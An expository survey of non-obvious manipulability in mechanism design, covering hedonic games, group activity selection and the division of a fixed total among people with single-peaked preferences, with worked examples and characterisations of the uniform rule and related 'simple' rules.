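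When only a few scores are possible, it can happen that no optimal mechanism satisfies non-obvious manipulability. Suppose the scores in an additively separable game with n people can only be −x, 0 or 1. If x is above 1, an optimal mechanism can satisfy the condition only if x is at least 2n − 3, which is 17 for ten people. If x is at most 1, some optimal mechanism satisfies it unless x is roughly between 2/n² and 1/n, apart from a small range that remains unsettled.

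Even when an optimal mechanism is not obviously manipulable, computing its outcome may take too long. Ferraioli and colleagues therefore design non-obviously manipulable mechanisms that run in polynomial time, so their running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of people. These mechanisms achieve an n-approximation in additively separable games and a 2-approximation in fractional ones. For additively separable games, no polynomial-time method can do better unless P = NP, even if everybody is honest.

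Flammini, Fomenko and Varricchio (2025), in *Non-obvious Manipulability in Hedonic Games with Friends Appreciation Preferences*, study a simpler case. Each person sees everybody else as a friend or an enemy and wants as many friends in her group as possible, and then as few enemies. An optimal mechanism is not obviously manipulable if it breaks ties in favour of fewer groups, but computing its outcome is NP-hard. Another mechanism that is not obviously manipulable runs in polynomial time and achieves an approximation factor close to 4 in large populations. The best known deterministic strategy-proof mechanism has a factor of n, the number of people. If people care first about avoiding enemies, every optimal mechanism is obviously manipulable.

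### Assigning people to activities

Fomenko and Varricchio (2026), in *Non-obvious Manipulability in the Additively Separable Group Activity Selection Problem*, add activities to this model. Each person's satisfaction is the value of her activity plus her scores for the others doing it. She may also do nothing, which is worth zero. Here, too, strategy-proof mechanisms can't guarantee a fixed fraction of the highest possible total satisfaction, even if no value or score is negative.

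Whether optimal mechanisms pass the weaker test depends on which numbers people may report. The following results hold for two or more activities.

| Values for activities | Scores for people | Optimal mechanisms that pass |
|---|---|---|
| any numbers, or any from zero up | any numbers, or any from zero up | all |
| 0 or 1 | any numbers | some |
| 0 or 1 | any from zero up | none |
| any numbers, or any from zero up | 0 or 1 | none |
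| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | unknown |

Limited scores cause trouble, as a small example shows. Gail values tennis at 1.5, chess at 0 and Hugo's company at 1, the highest score allowed for company. Suppose Hugo values chess at 3, tennis at 0 and Gail's company at 1. The total is 5 if they both play chess and 4.5 if each plays their favourite game, so if Gail is honest, she has to play chess and gets only 1.

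If she claims to value tennis at 4, she is certain to play it, which improves her worst case to 1.5. Moving her to chess with Hugo would add at most 2 to the total for their company. If scores had no upper limit, Hugo could report such a high score for her company that she would have to play chess whatever she claimed.

Computing the best assignment is NP-hard with three or more activities, so Fomenko and Varricchio also look for good approximations. If values and scores may both be negative, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best total unless P = NP.

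If only the scores for people may be negative, a polynomial-time mechanism passes the test and guarantees at least 1/n² of the best total for n people, or 1 per cent for ten people. It repeatedly assigns one person or a pair to an unused activity, choosing whichever option adds most to the total. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better fraction in general unless P = NP.

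The guarantee is much better when no values are negative. With at most two activities, the best assignment can be found in polynomial time, and optimal mechanisms are not obviously manipulable. With m activities, where m is at least three, a simple mechanism that is not obviously manipulable gives a (2 − 1/m)-approximation. It sends everybody to the activity with the highest total value or each person to her own favourite, whichever gives the higher total. With three activities, this always achieves at least 60 per cent of the best total.

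## Which rules work when people want a certain amount and no more?

Someone may want five hours of paid work this week and be less happy with either three or eight. The division problem is to share out a fixed total, with nothing left over, among people with single-peaked preferences of this kind. Only one efficient rule that treats everybody alike is strategy-proof, as Sprumont (1991) showed in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, but many satisfy the weaker requirement of non-obvious manipulability (NOM).

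### A fixed total and four peaks

Suppose a task takes 12 hours and four people share it at a fixed hourly wage. Jack wants to work 1 hour, Kira 2, Leo 5 and Mona 8. These amounts, called their peaks, add up to 16, so there is excess demand for the hours. If the task took 20 hours, there would be excess supply.

Single-peaked preferences are natural here because every hour brings the same pay, while each further hour of lost leisure hurts more than the last. Thomson's (2014) survey, *Fully allocating a commodity among agents with single-peaked preferences*, gives the example of a price stuck at the wrong level, where buyers or sellers can't all trade the amounts they want and somebody has to ration them. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2023), in *All sequential allotment rules are obviously strategy-proof*, mention investors dividing the shares in a risky project and hobby gardeners dividing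 a plot of land. Preferences aren't always single-peaked, though. Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2025), in *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences*, describe farmers who lose a subsidy if their share of irrigation water falls within a certain band, so they would rather have a little less or a little more.

Under excess demand, a division is efficient exactly when nobody gets more than her peak. Suppose Jack got 2 hours, one more than he wants. Somebody else would then have to get less than their peak, because otherwise the hours would add up to more than 16. Moving a little work from Jack to that person would make both better off. Conversely, if nobody gets more than her peak, any other division gives somebody fewer hours and makes that person worse off. By the same reasoning, a division is efficient under excess supply exactly when everybody gets at least her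 peak. If the peaks add up to exactly the total, everybody must get her peak.

Many divisions meet this condition. Mona could have 8 hours, Leo 4 and the other two none, for example.

### Three ways to share a shortage

Thomson presents several rules as attempts to equalise people's sacrifices, each using a different measure of sacrifice. Two of them and the uniform rule are the best known.

- The uniform rule sets a common cap. Everybody gets her peak or the cap, whichever is lower.
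- The equal-distance rule gives everybody the same number of hours less than her peak, except that nobody's hours can fall below zero.
- The proportional rule gives everybody the same fraction of her peak.

In the example, the cap is 4.5 hours, the common distance is 1 hour and the common fraction is three quarters.

| | Jack | Kira | Leo | Mona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Uniform rule | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
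| Equal-distance rule | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Proportional rule | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 6 |

Under excess supply, the uniform rule sets a common minimum instead of a cap, and the other two rules add hours to people's peaks instead of subtracting them. If the task took 20 hours, the uniform rule would give Jack and Kira 3.5 hours each and leave Leo and Mona at their peaks. The equal-distance rule would give each person one hour more than her peak, and the proportional rule would multiply all peaks by 1.25. If nobody wants any hours, the proportional rule divides them equally.

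We can also understand the uniform rule by letting the total grow from zero. At first, all four people share the hours equally. When each has 1 hour, Jack has what he wants and drops out. Kira drops out at 2 hours, and Leo and Mona share the next hours equally until they have 5 each. Mona then gets the rest until she has 8. Thomson notes that Maimonides recommended the same procedure for dividing an estate among people with conflicting claims.

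Thomson cites a proof, by Schummer and himself, that the uniform rule always makes the gap between the largest and smallest shares as small as efficiency allows. He also reports the criticism that the rule gives the people with the lowest peaks everything they want at the expense of the rest, and then ignores how the rest differ from one another. For example, Leo ends up half an hour short of his peak and Mona three and a half hours short.

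### Why strategy-proofness leaves only the uniform rule

The uniform rule is strategy-proof. Leo would like more than 4.5 hours, but if he reports any other peak above 4.5, the cap stays at 4.5. If he reports less than 4.5, he gets less. The same is true of Mona, and Jack and Kira already get their peaks.

The other two rules reward exaggeration. If Mona reports 9 instead of 8, she gets about 7.7 hours instead of 7 under the equal-distance rule, and about 6.4 instead of 6 under the proportional rule.

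Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only rule that is efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof. The result still holds if envy-freeness replaces anonymity. Ching (1994), in *An alternative characterization of the uniform rule*, strengthened both versions by replacing anonymity and envy-freeness with a weaker condition, equal treatment of equals, which means that people with the same preferences do equally well.

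A rule can meet any two of the three requirements and fail the third. Giving everybody 3 hours regardless of their reports is strategy-proof and treats equals equally, but it is inefficient. The proportional rule fails only strategy-proofness. A queue, in which people take what they want in a fixed order until the hours run out, fails only equal treatment. If Mona comes first and Leo second, Mona gets 8 hours, Leo gets 4, and the others get none.

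Sprumont first proves that, under an efficient and strategy-proof rule, a person's own preferences affect her share only through her peak. Suppose Leo's share changed when he reported different preferences with the same peak. Because the rule is efficient, both shares would be on the same side of his peak, so he would prefer the closer one under either set of preferences. If his true preferences gave him the farther share, he would therefore gain by reporting the other set.

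Suppose two people share 12 hours and both report a peak of 12. Equal treatment and efficiency then require that each get 6 hours. Now suppose the first person's peak is 8 instead.

- If she got less than 6 hours, she would gain by reporting 12.
- If she got more than 6, someone in her place whose peak really was 12 would gain by reporting 8.

She must therefore get exactly 6. If her peak is 4, an efficient rule gives her at most 4 hours. Suppose she got only 3. She would also get 3 if she had the same peak but preferred 6 hours to 3, and she would then gain by reporting 12. So she must get 4. The uniform rule gives these same shares, and similar steps cover the remaining cases.

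More rules are possible if people need not be treated equally. Sequential allotment rules start from guaranteed amounts, which may differ from person to person, for instance to reward seniority, and adjust them step by step. According to Arribillaga and colleagues, Barberà, Jackson and Neme showed in 1997 that these are exactly the rules that are efficient, strategy-proof and replacement monotonic. Replacement monotonic means that if a change in one person's report raises her share, nobody else's share rises, and if it lowers her share, nobody else's falls. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that when the good comes in whole units, every sequential allotment rule is also obviously strategy-proof, by constructing a game for each rule in which honesty is an obviously dominant strategy.

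The division problem therefore has a much better solution than voting does, even under strategy-proofness, the strictest test. But strategy-proofness excludes every other rule that treats people alike, including any that takes account of how much more Mona wants than Leo.

### Why the equal-distance and proportional rules fail

In their original form, the equal-distance and proportional rules fail strategy-proofness and even the weaker requirement of NOM. Arribillaga and Bonifacio show the NOM failure with a two-person example. Suppose Nora and Omar share 12 hours of work. Nora's peak is 4 hours, but she would rather not work at all than work 6. Omar wants no hours.

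There are 8 hours too many, so the equal-distance rule gives Nora and Omar each 4 hours more than their peak. Nora works 8 hours if she is honest. If she reports 0 instead, there are 12 hours too many and she works 6, which she prefers. The lie also improves her worst case. If she is honest, her worst case is the 8 hours she works now. If she reports 0, she never works more than 6 hours, whatever Omar reports, and she likes anything from 0 to 6 hours better than 8.

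Under the proportional rule, an honest Nora has to work all 12 hours if Omar reports 0, because his share of the total is then zero. If she reports 0 herself, she works 6 hours when Omar also reports 0 and none when he reports anything else. Reporting 0 therefore improves her worst case from 12 hours to 6.

The proportional half of this example depends on what the rule does when nobody wants any hours. If Nora reported a tenth of an hour instead of 0, she might still have to work all 12. But exaggeration can also be an obvious manipulation, as in the group of four. Suppose nobody may report a peak above 12, and Mona would rather work all 12 hours than only 2.2.

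| Mona's lowest possible hours | If she reports 8 | If she reports 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-distance rule | 0 | 3 |
| Proportional rule | 2.2 | 3 |

She gets these amounts when the other three all report 12. If she also reports 12, equal treatment gives her a quarter of the hours. The lie may also leave her with all 12 hours, but by assumption she prefers that to the worst she could get by being honest. Reporting 12 is therefore an obvious manipulation under both rules.

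Thomson reports that when people know one another's preferences and each responds as well as possible to the others' reports, the equal-distance rule leads to the uniform division for their true peaks. In the example, Jack could report 8.5, Kira 9.5, and Leo and Mona 12 each. These reports add up to 42 hours, 30 more than the 12 available, so each person gets 7.5 hours less than they reported. That gives the uniform division of 1, 2, 4.5 and 4.5 hours, and nobody can do better by changing their report. A version of the proportional rule that treats shortage and surplus symmetrically also leads to the uniform division.

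If Nora or Mona is honest, she may get an amount she likes less than equal division, which is 6 hours for Nora and 3 for Mona. Each can rule this out by lying.

### Simple rules

A rule can remove the reason for such lies by never giving an honest person anything worse than equal division. Arribillaga and Bonifacio define a family of rules that do this and call them simple. Under excess demand, a simple rule works in two steps:

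1. Everybody whose peak is at or below equal division gets her peak. Everybody else gets equal division for the time being.
2. The rule distributes the remaining hours among the people in the second group, without giving anybody more than her peak.

In the first step, Jack gets 1 hour, Kira 2, and Leo and Mona 3 each. That leaves 3 hours, because Jack wants 2 hours less than equal division and Kira wants 1 hour less. A simple rule gives Jack and Kira exactly what they want because they ease the shortage.

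The second step is a claims problem, in which people's claims add up to at least the amount available, as when creditors divide what is left of a bankrupt firm. Here the amount is 3 hours. Leo claims 2, the difference between his peak and equal division, and Mona claims 5. The claims exceed the amount by 4 hours, and the four peaks exceed the total by the same number. These two excesses are always equal, so there is always enough demand for the remaining hours.

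Any method for solving claims problems gives a simple rule. Arribillaga and Bonifacio consider three:

| Method | Leo's extra hours | Mona's extra hours | Final division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1, 2, 4.5, 4.5 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| Proportional awards | 0.86 | 2.14 | 1, 2, 3.86, 5.14 |

Equal awards gives both people the same amount, unless one of them claims less than that, and leads to the uniform rule. Equal losses reduces each claim by the same amount λ but not below zero, so a person who claims c receives max{0, c − λ}. (The formula in the paper has "min" by mistake.) In the example λ is 2, so Leo gets nothing extra and Mona gets 3 hours. Proportional awards gives each of them three sevenths of their claim.

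Simple rules can also favour particular people. One could meet Leo's claim in full before giving Mona anything, so Leo would get 5 hours and Mona 4. In this example, a simple rule can give Leo anything from 3 to 5 hours, and Mona gets the rest of the 9 hours that Jack and Kira leave. The sequential allotment rules that start from equal division are also simple.

Under excess supply, the steps run in reverse. If the task took 20 hours, equal division would be 5 hours each. Leo and Mona, who want at least that much, would get their peaks of 5 and 8. Jack and Kira would start at 5 hours each, bringing the total to 23 hours, 3 too many. Their claims on this reduction would be 4 and 3 hours. Equal losses would cut Jack's share by 2 hours and Kira's by 1, leaving them with 3 and 4 hours, each 2 hours above their peak.

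Simple rules follow the equal-distance principle only in part. Under the original equal-distance rule, all four people work one hour less than they want. Under the equal-losses version, Jack and Kira give up nothing, while Leo and Mona give up 2 hours each. One criticism of the uniform rule is that some people get all they want while the rest bear the whole burden. This applies to every simple rule, and a simple rule can change only how the rest share that burden.

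The provisional equal division in the first step is essential. Suppose a rule gave Jack and Kira their peaks and then applied the equal-distance principle directly to Leo and Mona. With their present peaks, Leo and Mona would get 3 and 6 hours, the same as under equal losses. But if Leo's peak were 4 and Mona's 9, they would get 2 and 7. Leo would then have an obvious manipulation: he could guarantee himself 3 hours by reporting a peak of 3, because the rule gives their peaks to all who want equal division or less under excess demand, and to all who want equal division or more under excess supply.

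### Why simple rules have no obvious manipulations

Leo's peak of 5 hours is above equal division, which is 3 hours. If he is honest, a simple rule gives him between 3 and 5 hours under excess demand and exactly 5 under excess supply. Because his preferences are single-peaked, he likes every amount in this range at least as much as 3 hours.

If each of the others wants 3 hours, they all get their peaks and exactly 3 hours remain for him. His worst case if he is honest is therefore 3 hours.

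Suppose he reports some other peak. If each of the others wants 3 hours, he again gets 3. Any report can leave him with equal division, so no lie has a better worst case than the truth. The same argument works for people whose peaks are below equal division.

Simple rules are efficient, so lying can't improve the best case either. Every simple rule is therefore not obviously manipulable.

### Why no other rule will do

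Arribillaga and Bonifacio also prove a converse. A rule is simple if and only if it has four properties:

- It is efficient.
- It is own-peak-only, meaning that a person's share doesn't change if she reports different preferences with the same peak.
- It satisfies the equal division guarantee, under which anybody whose peak is exactly equal division gets that amount.
- It is not obviously manipulable.

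Sprumont showed that efficiency and strategy-proofness imply the second property. NOM is too weak to imply it, so it is a separate requirement here. It makes rules easy to use because people need to report only one number.

The equal division guarantee is a mild fairness condition, and for own-peak-only rules it follows from either of two better-known ones. One requires that everybody like her share at least as much as equal division, so if equal division is 3 hours, somebody who wants exactly 3 must get 3. The other is envy-freeness. If somebody who wants 3 hours got 4, another person would have to get less than 3. The first person's share depends only on her peak, so she would still get 4 if she wanted 3 but preferred the other person's share to her own, and she would then envy that person.

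A simple rule clearly has the first three properties, and it has the fourth by the previous argument. Conversely, take any rule with all four properties and suppose there is excess demand. By efficiency, everybody gets at most her peak, and two cases remain.

Suppose first that Kira, whose peak of 2 is below equal division, got only 1 hour. Because the rule is own-peak-only, she would still get 1 hour if she preferred 3 hours to 1. She could then report a peak of 3, and the guarantee would give her 3 hours whatever the others reported. This lie would be an obvious manipulation, because its only possible outcome would be better for her than one she could get by telling the truth. The rule must therefore give Kira her full 2 hours.

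Now suppose that Mona, whose peak is above equal division, got less than 3 hours. She would prefer 3 hours, which is closer to her peak, so reporting a peak of 3 would again be an obvious manipulation. Mona must therefore get at least 3 hours and, by efficiency, no more than 8, as a simple rule requires. The same argument with the inequalities reversed covers excess supply.

By itself, the mild guarantee protects only people who want exactly 3 hours. But anyone can claim to want that amount, so a person whom the rule treated worse than equal division would have an obvious way to gain by lying. To satisfy NOM, the rule must therefore treat everyone at least as well as equal division would.

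None of the four properties is redundant, because for each of them some rule fails it and satisfies the other three.

**Efficiency.** A rule that always gives everybody 3 hours is inefficient but has the other three properties.

The queue meets every condition except the guarantee, since the last person may want 3 hours and get none. So non-obvious manipulability doesn't ensure fairness by itself.

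**NOM.** *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) describes a rule that follows the uniform rule unless there is excess demand, in which case people choose in order of their peaks, lowest first. Under this rule, Jack, Kira and Leo get their peaks and Mona gets the remaining 4 hours. But if the others all wanted 4 hours, she would get none, and she can guarantee herself 3 hours by reporting a peak of 3.

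**Own-peak-onliness.** Arribillaga and Bonifacio construct a rule that follows the uniform rule with one exception. If Jack has the lowest peak, the others want at least 12 hours between them and Jack prefers no work to 3 hours, the rule treats him as if his peak were 0. When these conditions hold, Jack gets no hours, although he wants 1, and the others get 2, 5 and 5. He could get his 1 hour by claiming to prefer 3 hours of work to none. This lie isn't obvious, because 3 hours is his worst possible outcome whether he lies or not.

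### A profitable lie under a simple rule

The uniform rule is the only simple rule that treats equals equally and is strategy-proof. Under the others, people can sometimes gain by lying. The equal-losses version, for example, gives Leo 3 hours and Mona 6. If Leo reports a peak of 8 instead of 5, his claim to extra hours rises from 2 to 5, the same as Mona's. They then get 1.5 extra hours each, so Leo works 4.5 hours instead of 3, which is closer to the 5 he wants.

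Whether this lie helps him depends on what the others want.

| Peaks of Jack, Kira and Mona | Leo's hours if he reports 5 | His hours if he reports 8 | Effect of the lie on him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 8 | 3 | 4.5 | better |
| 8, 8 and 8 | 3 | 3 | none |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 5 | 6 | worse |
| 1, 2 and 1 | 5 | 8 | worse |

The lie isn't an obvious manipulation. Leo gets between 3 and 5 hours if he is honest, and between 3 and 8 if he lies. His best case is 5 hours either way. His worst case is 3 hours if he is honest, and if he lies, it is 3 or 8 hours, whichever he likes less.

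If Leo knew the other peaks, he could do better still by reporting 9. That would raise his claim to 6 hours and give him exactly the 5 hours he wants, leaving Mona with 4. Mona could respond by exaggerating too. If both report 12, their claims are equal and they get 4.5 hours each, as in the uniform division. The equal-losses version takes account of the difference between Leo and Mona unless both exaggerate as much as they can.

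## How much more can be asked before only the uniform rule is left?

Every simple rule is efficient and gives an honest person something she likes at least as much as equal division. Simple rules can otherwise differ a lot, and a designer may want to add requirements. Some requirements would leave many rules to choose from, and others would leave only the uniform rule.

### Equal treatment and envy

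Suppose Leo and Mona each want all 12 hours of work, and Jack and Kira want none. A simple rule may still give Leo 4 hours and Mona 8.

Equal treatment of equals excludes this rule but leaves many others. As Arribillaga and Bonifacio point out, a simple rule treats equals equally whenever its method for dividing the remaining hours gives the same amount to people with the same claim. Equal awards, equal losses and proportional awards all do this. If rules also had to be strategy-proof, only the uniform rule would be left.

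Envy-freeness is much more demanding than equal treatment. With peaks of 1, 2, 5 and 8 hours, the equal-losses version gives Leo 3 hours and Mona 6. Leo wants 5, so he may well prefer Mona's share. *Strategy-proofness, tops-only, and the uniform rule* (2012) shows that the uniform rule is the only efficient and envy-free rule under which nobody can gain by reporting her true peak but otherwise false preferences. Every own-peak-only rule meets that condition, so the uniform rule is the only envy-free simple rule.

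To see why, suppose an efficient, own-peak-only and envy-free rule divides the hours differently from the uniform rule. Somebody must then get less than under the uniform rule. Say Leo gets 4 hours instead of 4.5. He would still get 4 if he had the same peak but liked every larger amount better than 4. To prevent envy in that case, the rule can't give anybody else more than 4 hours. But Jack and Kira get at most 1 and 2 hours, so the four shares add up to at most 11 hours instead of 12.

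The variety that equal treatment allows also depends on people reporting honestly. Bochet, Sakai and Thomson (2024), in *Preference manipulations lead to the uniform rule*, treat several families of rules that aren't strategy-proof as games in which everyone chooses what to report. As their title indicates, manipulation can lead back to the uniform division, as it did when Leo and Mona both exaggerated.

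### Larger shares for higher peaks

Equal treatment doesn't restrict how a rule divides hours between people with different peaks. A simple rule could meet the smallest peaks first and split the hours equally between people with the same peak. Leo would then get 5 hours and Mona only 4, although she wants more than he does.

Peak responsiveness excludes such rules by requiring that a person whose peak is at least as high as another's get at least as large a share. It implies equal treatment, because two people with the same peak must then get the same share.

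For own-peak-only rules that are not obviously manipulable, it also implies the equal division guarantee. Suppose Kira wanted exactly 3 hours and the rule gave her 2. If she claimed the highest peak allowed, nobody else could get more than she did, so she would get at least 3 hours whatever the others reported. Her share depends only on her peak, so an honest report would still give her 2 hours even if she preferred every amount from 3 to 12 to that. Claiming the highest peak would then be an obvious manipulation. If the rule gave her 4 hours instead, she could claim a peak of 0 and be sure of getting at most 3.

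Equal treatment alone still leaves rules other than the uniform rule. Arribillaga and Bonifacio describe one that follows the uniform rule with one exception. If the peaks of two particular people, say Leo and Mona, add up to exactly 12 hours, and nobody else has the same peak as either of them, those two get their peaks and the others get nothing. This rule is efficient, own-peak-only and not obviously manipulable, and it treats equals equally. Kira may want 3 hours and get none, but she has no obvious manipulation because she could get nothing no matter what she reports.

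Peak responsiveness can therefore replace the guarantee in the main characterisation. The rules that are efficient, own-peak-only, peak responsive and not obviously manipulable are exactly the peak-responsive simple rules, which include the versions based on equal awards, equal losses and proportional awards. The original equal-distance rule has the first three properties but is obviously manipulable, and it can give less than 3 hours to someone who wants exactly 3.

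### When people start with different amounts

Equal division is a natural starting point if nobody has a prior claim to the hours. But suppose the four already have shifts and want to rearrange them. Jack has 4 hours, Kira and Leo have 3 each, and Mona has 2. Their peaks are still 1, 2, 5 and 8.

Arribillaga and Bonifacio adapt their characterisation by replacing equal division with each person's own endowment, here her present shift. Anybody who wants exactly her present hours is now guaranteed to keep them. In the example, Jack and Kira want fewer hours than they have, so they get their peaks and release 4 hours. Leo then gets between 3 and 5 hours, and Mona between 2 and 8. Nobody gets an amount she likes less than her present shift.

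The uniform rule has a counterpart here that gives Leo and Mona 2 extra hours each, and ruling out envy again leaves only that rule. *The uniform rule in economies with single-peaked preferences, endowments and population-monotonicity* shows that no other efficient rule both depends only on peaks and endowments and ensures that nobody prefers another person's change in hours to her own.

### What should happen when somebody leaves?

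Suppose Jack accepts his share and goes home, and the others use the rule again to divide the remaining hours among themselves. A rule is consistent if everyone who stays always gets the same amount as before, whoever leaves. Under a consistent rule, people have no reason to reopen the division after some of them have settled.

The uniform rule is consistent. It gives the four people 1, 2, 4.5 and 4.5 hours. After Jack leaves with 1 hour, a cap of 4.5 still makes the other three shares add up to the remaining 11. The original equal-distance rule is also consistent, because the common distance stays the same.

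The equal-losses version, with 3 hours for Leo and 6 for Mona, isn't consistent. If Jack and Kira leave with their 3 hours, Leo and Mona have 9 hours to share. Equal division is then 4.5 hours, and both want more than that, so any simple rule must give them 4.5 each. The same argument shows that a consistent simple rule must give Leo and Mona 4.5 hours each from the start. When people who want little leave, equal division rises for the others, and so does the minimum that a simple rule must give them.

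*Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* proves that the uniform rule is the only efficient, consistent and not obviously manipulable rule that satisfies the equal division guarantee. The theorem doesn't assume that the rule is own-peak-only, which makes one step of the proof harder. The proof below is for excess demand, and the proof for excess supply is symmetric.

1. If everybody wants at least equal division, everybody gets exactly that. Anyone who got less could secure equal division by reporting it as her peak, which would be an obvious manipulation. So nobody gets less, and then nobody can get more either.
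2. Anybody who wants no more than equal division gets her peak.
3. Take the person with the lowest peak. If that peak is below equal division, she gets it by step 2 and leaves. By consistency, the others' shares don't change, so the same argument applies to them. This continues until everybody left wants at least equal division, and step 1 then settles their shares.

In the example, Jack leaves with 1 hour, Kira leaves with 2, and Leo and Mona split the remaining 9 equally, which is the uniform division.

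Step 2 is the hard one. Suppose Kira, whose peak is 2 hours, got only 1. The argument for own-peak-only rules relied on her preferring 3 hours to 1. But if her share can depend on the rest of her preferences, the rule might give her 1 hour only when she prefers 1 to 3. Asking for 3 would then make her worse off.

The proof gets around this by adding people until equal division falls between Kira's share and her peak. Suppose 20 newcomers join, each with a peak of 1.5 hours, and the task grows by 30 hours. There are now 24 people and 42 hours, so equal division is 1.75 hours. Let the newcomers prefer 1.75 hours to any amount below 1.5, however close. (Such preferences drop abruptly just below the peak, which the paper's definition of single-peakedness allows.)

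The peaks add up to 46 hours, so there is still excess demand and no newcomer gets more than 1.5. A newcomer who got less could secure 1.75 hours by asking for that amount, which would be an obvious manipulation. So the newcomers get 1.5 hours each, or 30 in total, which leaves 12 hours for the original four.

If the newcomers leave, the original problem remains, so by consistency Kira must get the same 1 hour in the larger group. But there she could secure 1.75 hours. Because 1.75 is closer to her peak of 2 than 1 is, and on the same side of it, she prefers 1.75 whatever the rest of her preferences look like, so she has an obvious manipulation. The rule must therefore give her 2 hours.

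The proof uses non-obvious manipulability only to show that nobody gets an amount she likes less than equal division. That property, together with efficiency and consistency, is enough to leave only the uniform rule. Earlier results had also gone from consistency to the uniform rule, without any condition on incentives. Thomson (1994), in *Consistent Solutions to the Problem of Fair Division When Preferences Are Single-Peaked*, found that essentially every consistent way of selecting efficient and envy-free divisions must include the uniform one. *A Note on Thomson's Characterizations of the Uniform Rule* shows that the uniform rule is the only efficient and envy-free rule that stays consistent when all but two people leave. It obtains a similar result when envy-freeness is replaced by the condition that everybody likes her share at least as much as equal division. The newer theorem replaces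 these fairness conditions with the weaker equal division guarantee and non-obvious manipulability.

All four properties are necessary, because for each one there is a rule that lacks it and has the other three.

| Rule | Hours for Jack, Kira, Leo and Mona | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division for everybody | 3, 3, 3, 3 | efficiency |
| A fixed queue, with Mona first and Leo second | 0, 0, 4, 8 | equal division guarantee |
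| Equal-losses version of a simple rule | 1, 2, 3, 6 | consistency |
| Lowest peak first under excess demand, otherwise the uniform rule | 1, 2, 5, 4 | non-obvious manipulability |

### From peaks to plateaus

So far, everybody has had a single best amount. But Leo might be equally happy with anything from 4 to 6 hours. Preferences are single-plateaued if the best amounts form an interval and amounts outside it get worse as one moves away on either side. Single-peaked preferences are the special case where the interval is a single point.

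Simple rules extend easily to such preferences. If the lower ends of the plateaus add up to more than the total, the rule treats those ends as peaks. If the upper ends add up to less than the total, it treats those as peaks. Otherwise, it can give everyone an amount on her plateau. Arribillaga and Bonifacio note that the extended rules remain efficient and not obviously manipulable, and that they satisfy the equal division guarantee.

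They also prove that no own-peak-only rule has all three of these properties if the range of allowed preferences extends at all beyond the single-plateaued ones.

For example, suppose Jack would most like to work 5 hours, but he loses a benefit payment if he works more than one. He likes 1 hour exactly as much as 3, and he likes anything in between less. The other three each want 3.5 hours and would prefer somewhat more than 3.5 to only 3. The total is again 12 hours.

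- Each of the other three must get between 3 and 3.5 hours. Anyone who got less than 3 would ask for 3. If one of them got more than 3.5, she would still get that amount if she had the same peak but preferred 3 hours to it, and she would then ask for 3.
- That leaves Jack with between 1.5 and 3 hours. He likes 3 best in this range and can secure it by asking, so he must get 3, and so must everybody else.
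- But then Jack could go down to 1 hour at no loss to himself, and the others could work 3 hours 40 minutes each, which they prefer to 3 hours. The rule is therefore inefficient.

The same conflict arises if Jack is indifferent between all amounts from 1 to 3 hours. So indifference is harmless among somebody's favorite amounts, but not among amounts they like less.

A set of preferences like this, which can't grow without making the properties incompatible, is called a maximal domain. Arribillaga and Bonifacio show that the single-plateaued preferences are a maximal domain for their properties, but not that they are the only one. Another maximal domain might replace some single-plateaued preferences with ones that have a flat top and another flat stretch lower down. The proof excludes these by comparing them with single-plateaued preferences that have the same top, so a domain without those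 single-plateaued preferences might be able to include them. Preferences with a dip, like Jack's, can't belong to any domain that includes all the single-peaked ones.

Ching and Serizawa proved in *A Maximal Domain for the Existence of Strategy-Proof Rules* (1998) that the single-plateaued preferences are the unique maximal domain that includes the single-peaked preferences and allows a rule satisfying strategy-proofness, efficiency and equal treatment. Every other such domain lies within it. Mizobuchi and Serizawa strengthened this result in *Maximal Domain for Strategy-Proof Rules in Allotment Economies* (2005) by assuming only that the domain includes a much smaller set of preferences, such as those where a person cares only about the distance from her peak.

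These theorems assume that the same rule must work for every total. Massó and Neme (2001), in *Maximal Domain of Preferences in the Division Problem*, show that strategy-proofness allows more preferences when the total is fixed. Suppose two people share 8 hours. Each would like all 8 but is indifferent between all amounts from 3 to 6. Giving them 4 hours each is efficient, because one can gain only by getting more than 6, which would leave the other worse off with less than 2. If they were instead indifferent between all amounts from 2 to 5, equal division would be inefficient, because one person could drop to 2 at no loss and the other would gain by getting 6. When the total can vary, every range of indifference below the top makes equal division inefficient for some total, so only the single-plateaued preferences remain.

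Weakening strategy-proofness to non-obvious manipulability thus gives a designer many more rules, but hardly any new preferences to use them for.

### Any preferences with one best amount

In their later paper on general preferences, Arribillaga and Bonifacio assume only that each person has a single best amount. Even the uniform rule is then obviously manipulable. Suppose Kira likes 2 hours best but prefers 3 to 2.5. If she is honest, the uniform rule may give her 2.5 hours, but she can secure 3 by asking for 3.

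The maximal-domain argument implies that no own-peak-only rule on this domain can be efficient, satisfy the equal division guarantee and have no obvious manipulations. Even without the guarantee, every two-person rule that is efficient, own-peak-only and not obviously manipulable is dictatorial.

The proof first shows that at least one person always gets her peak. Suppose Nora and Omar share 12 hours, with peaks of 4 and 6, and the rule gives them 5 and 7. Omar's preferences may now rank 8 hours above 7, even though his peak is 6. If they did, the rule would still give him 7 hours, but both would be better off if Nora worked 4 hours and Omar 8, so the rule would be inefficient.

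Next, suppose Nora gets her 4 hours against one of Omar's reports but not against another. The first report can leave Omar with 8 hours, which might be the amount he hates most. The second report never leaves him with 8, so it would be an obvious manipulation. Nora must therefore get 4 hours whenever she reports a peak of 4, whatever Omar reports. The same argument applies to every other amount, so for each one, either Nora or Omar must be guaranteed that amount when they report it as their peak. If Nora is guaranteed 4 hours, Omar can't be guaranteed 5, say, because 4 and 5 don't add up to 12. A similar comparison with a third amount shows that one of them must have the guarantee for every amount.

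With more than two people, every efficient own-peak-only rule is bossy, meaning that somebody can sometimes change other people's shares without changing her own. Suppose everybody wants all 12 hours, so at least two people get less than they want. If the rule weren't bossy, those two people's preferences among smaller shares could change without affecting anybody's share. Both might then prefer a different split of their combined hours, and the rule would be inefficient.

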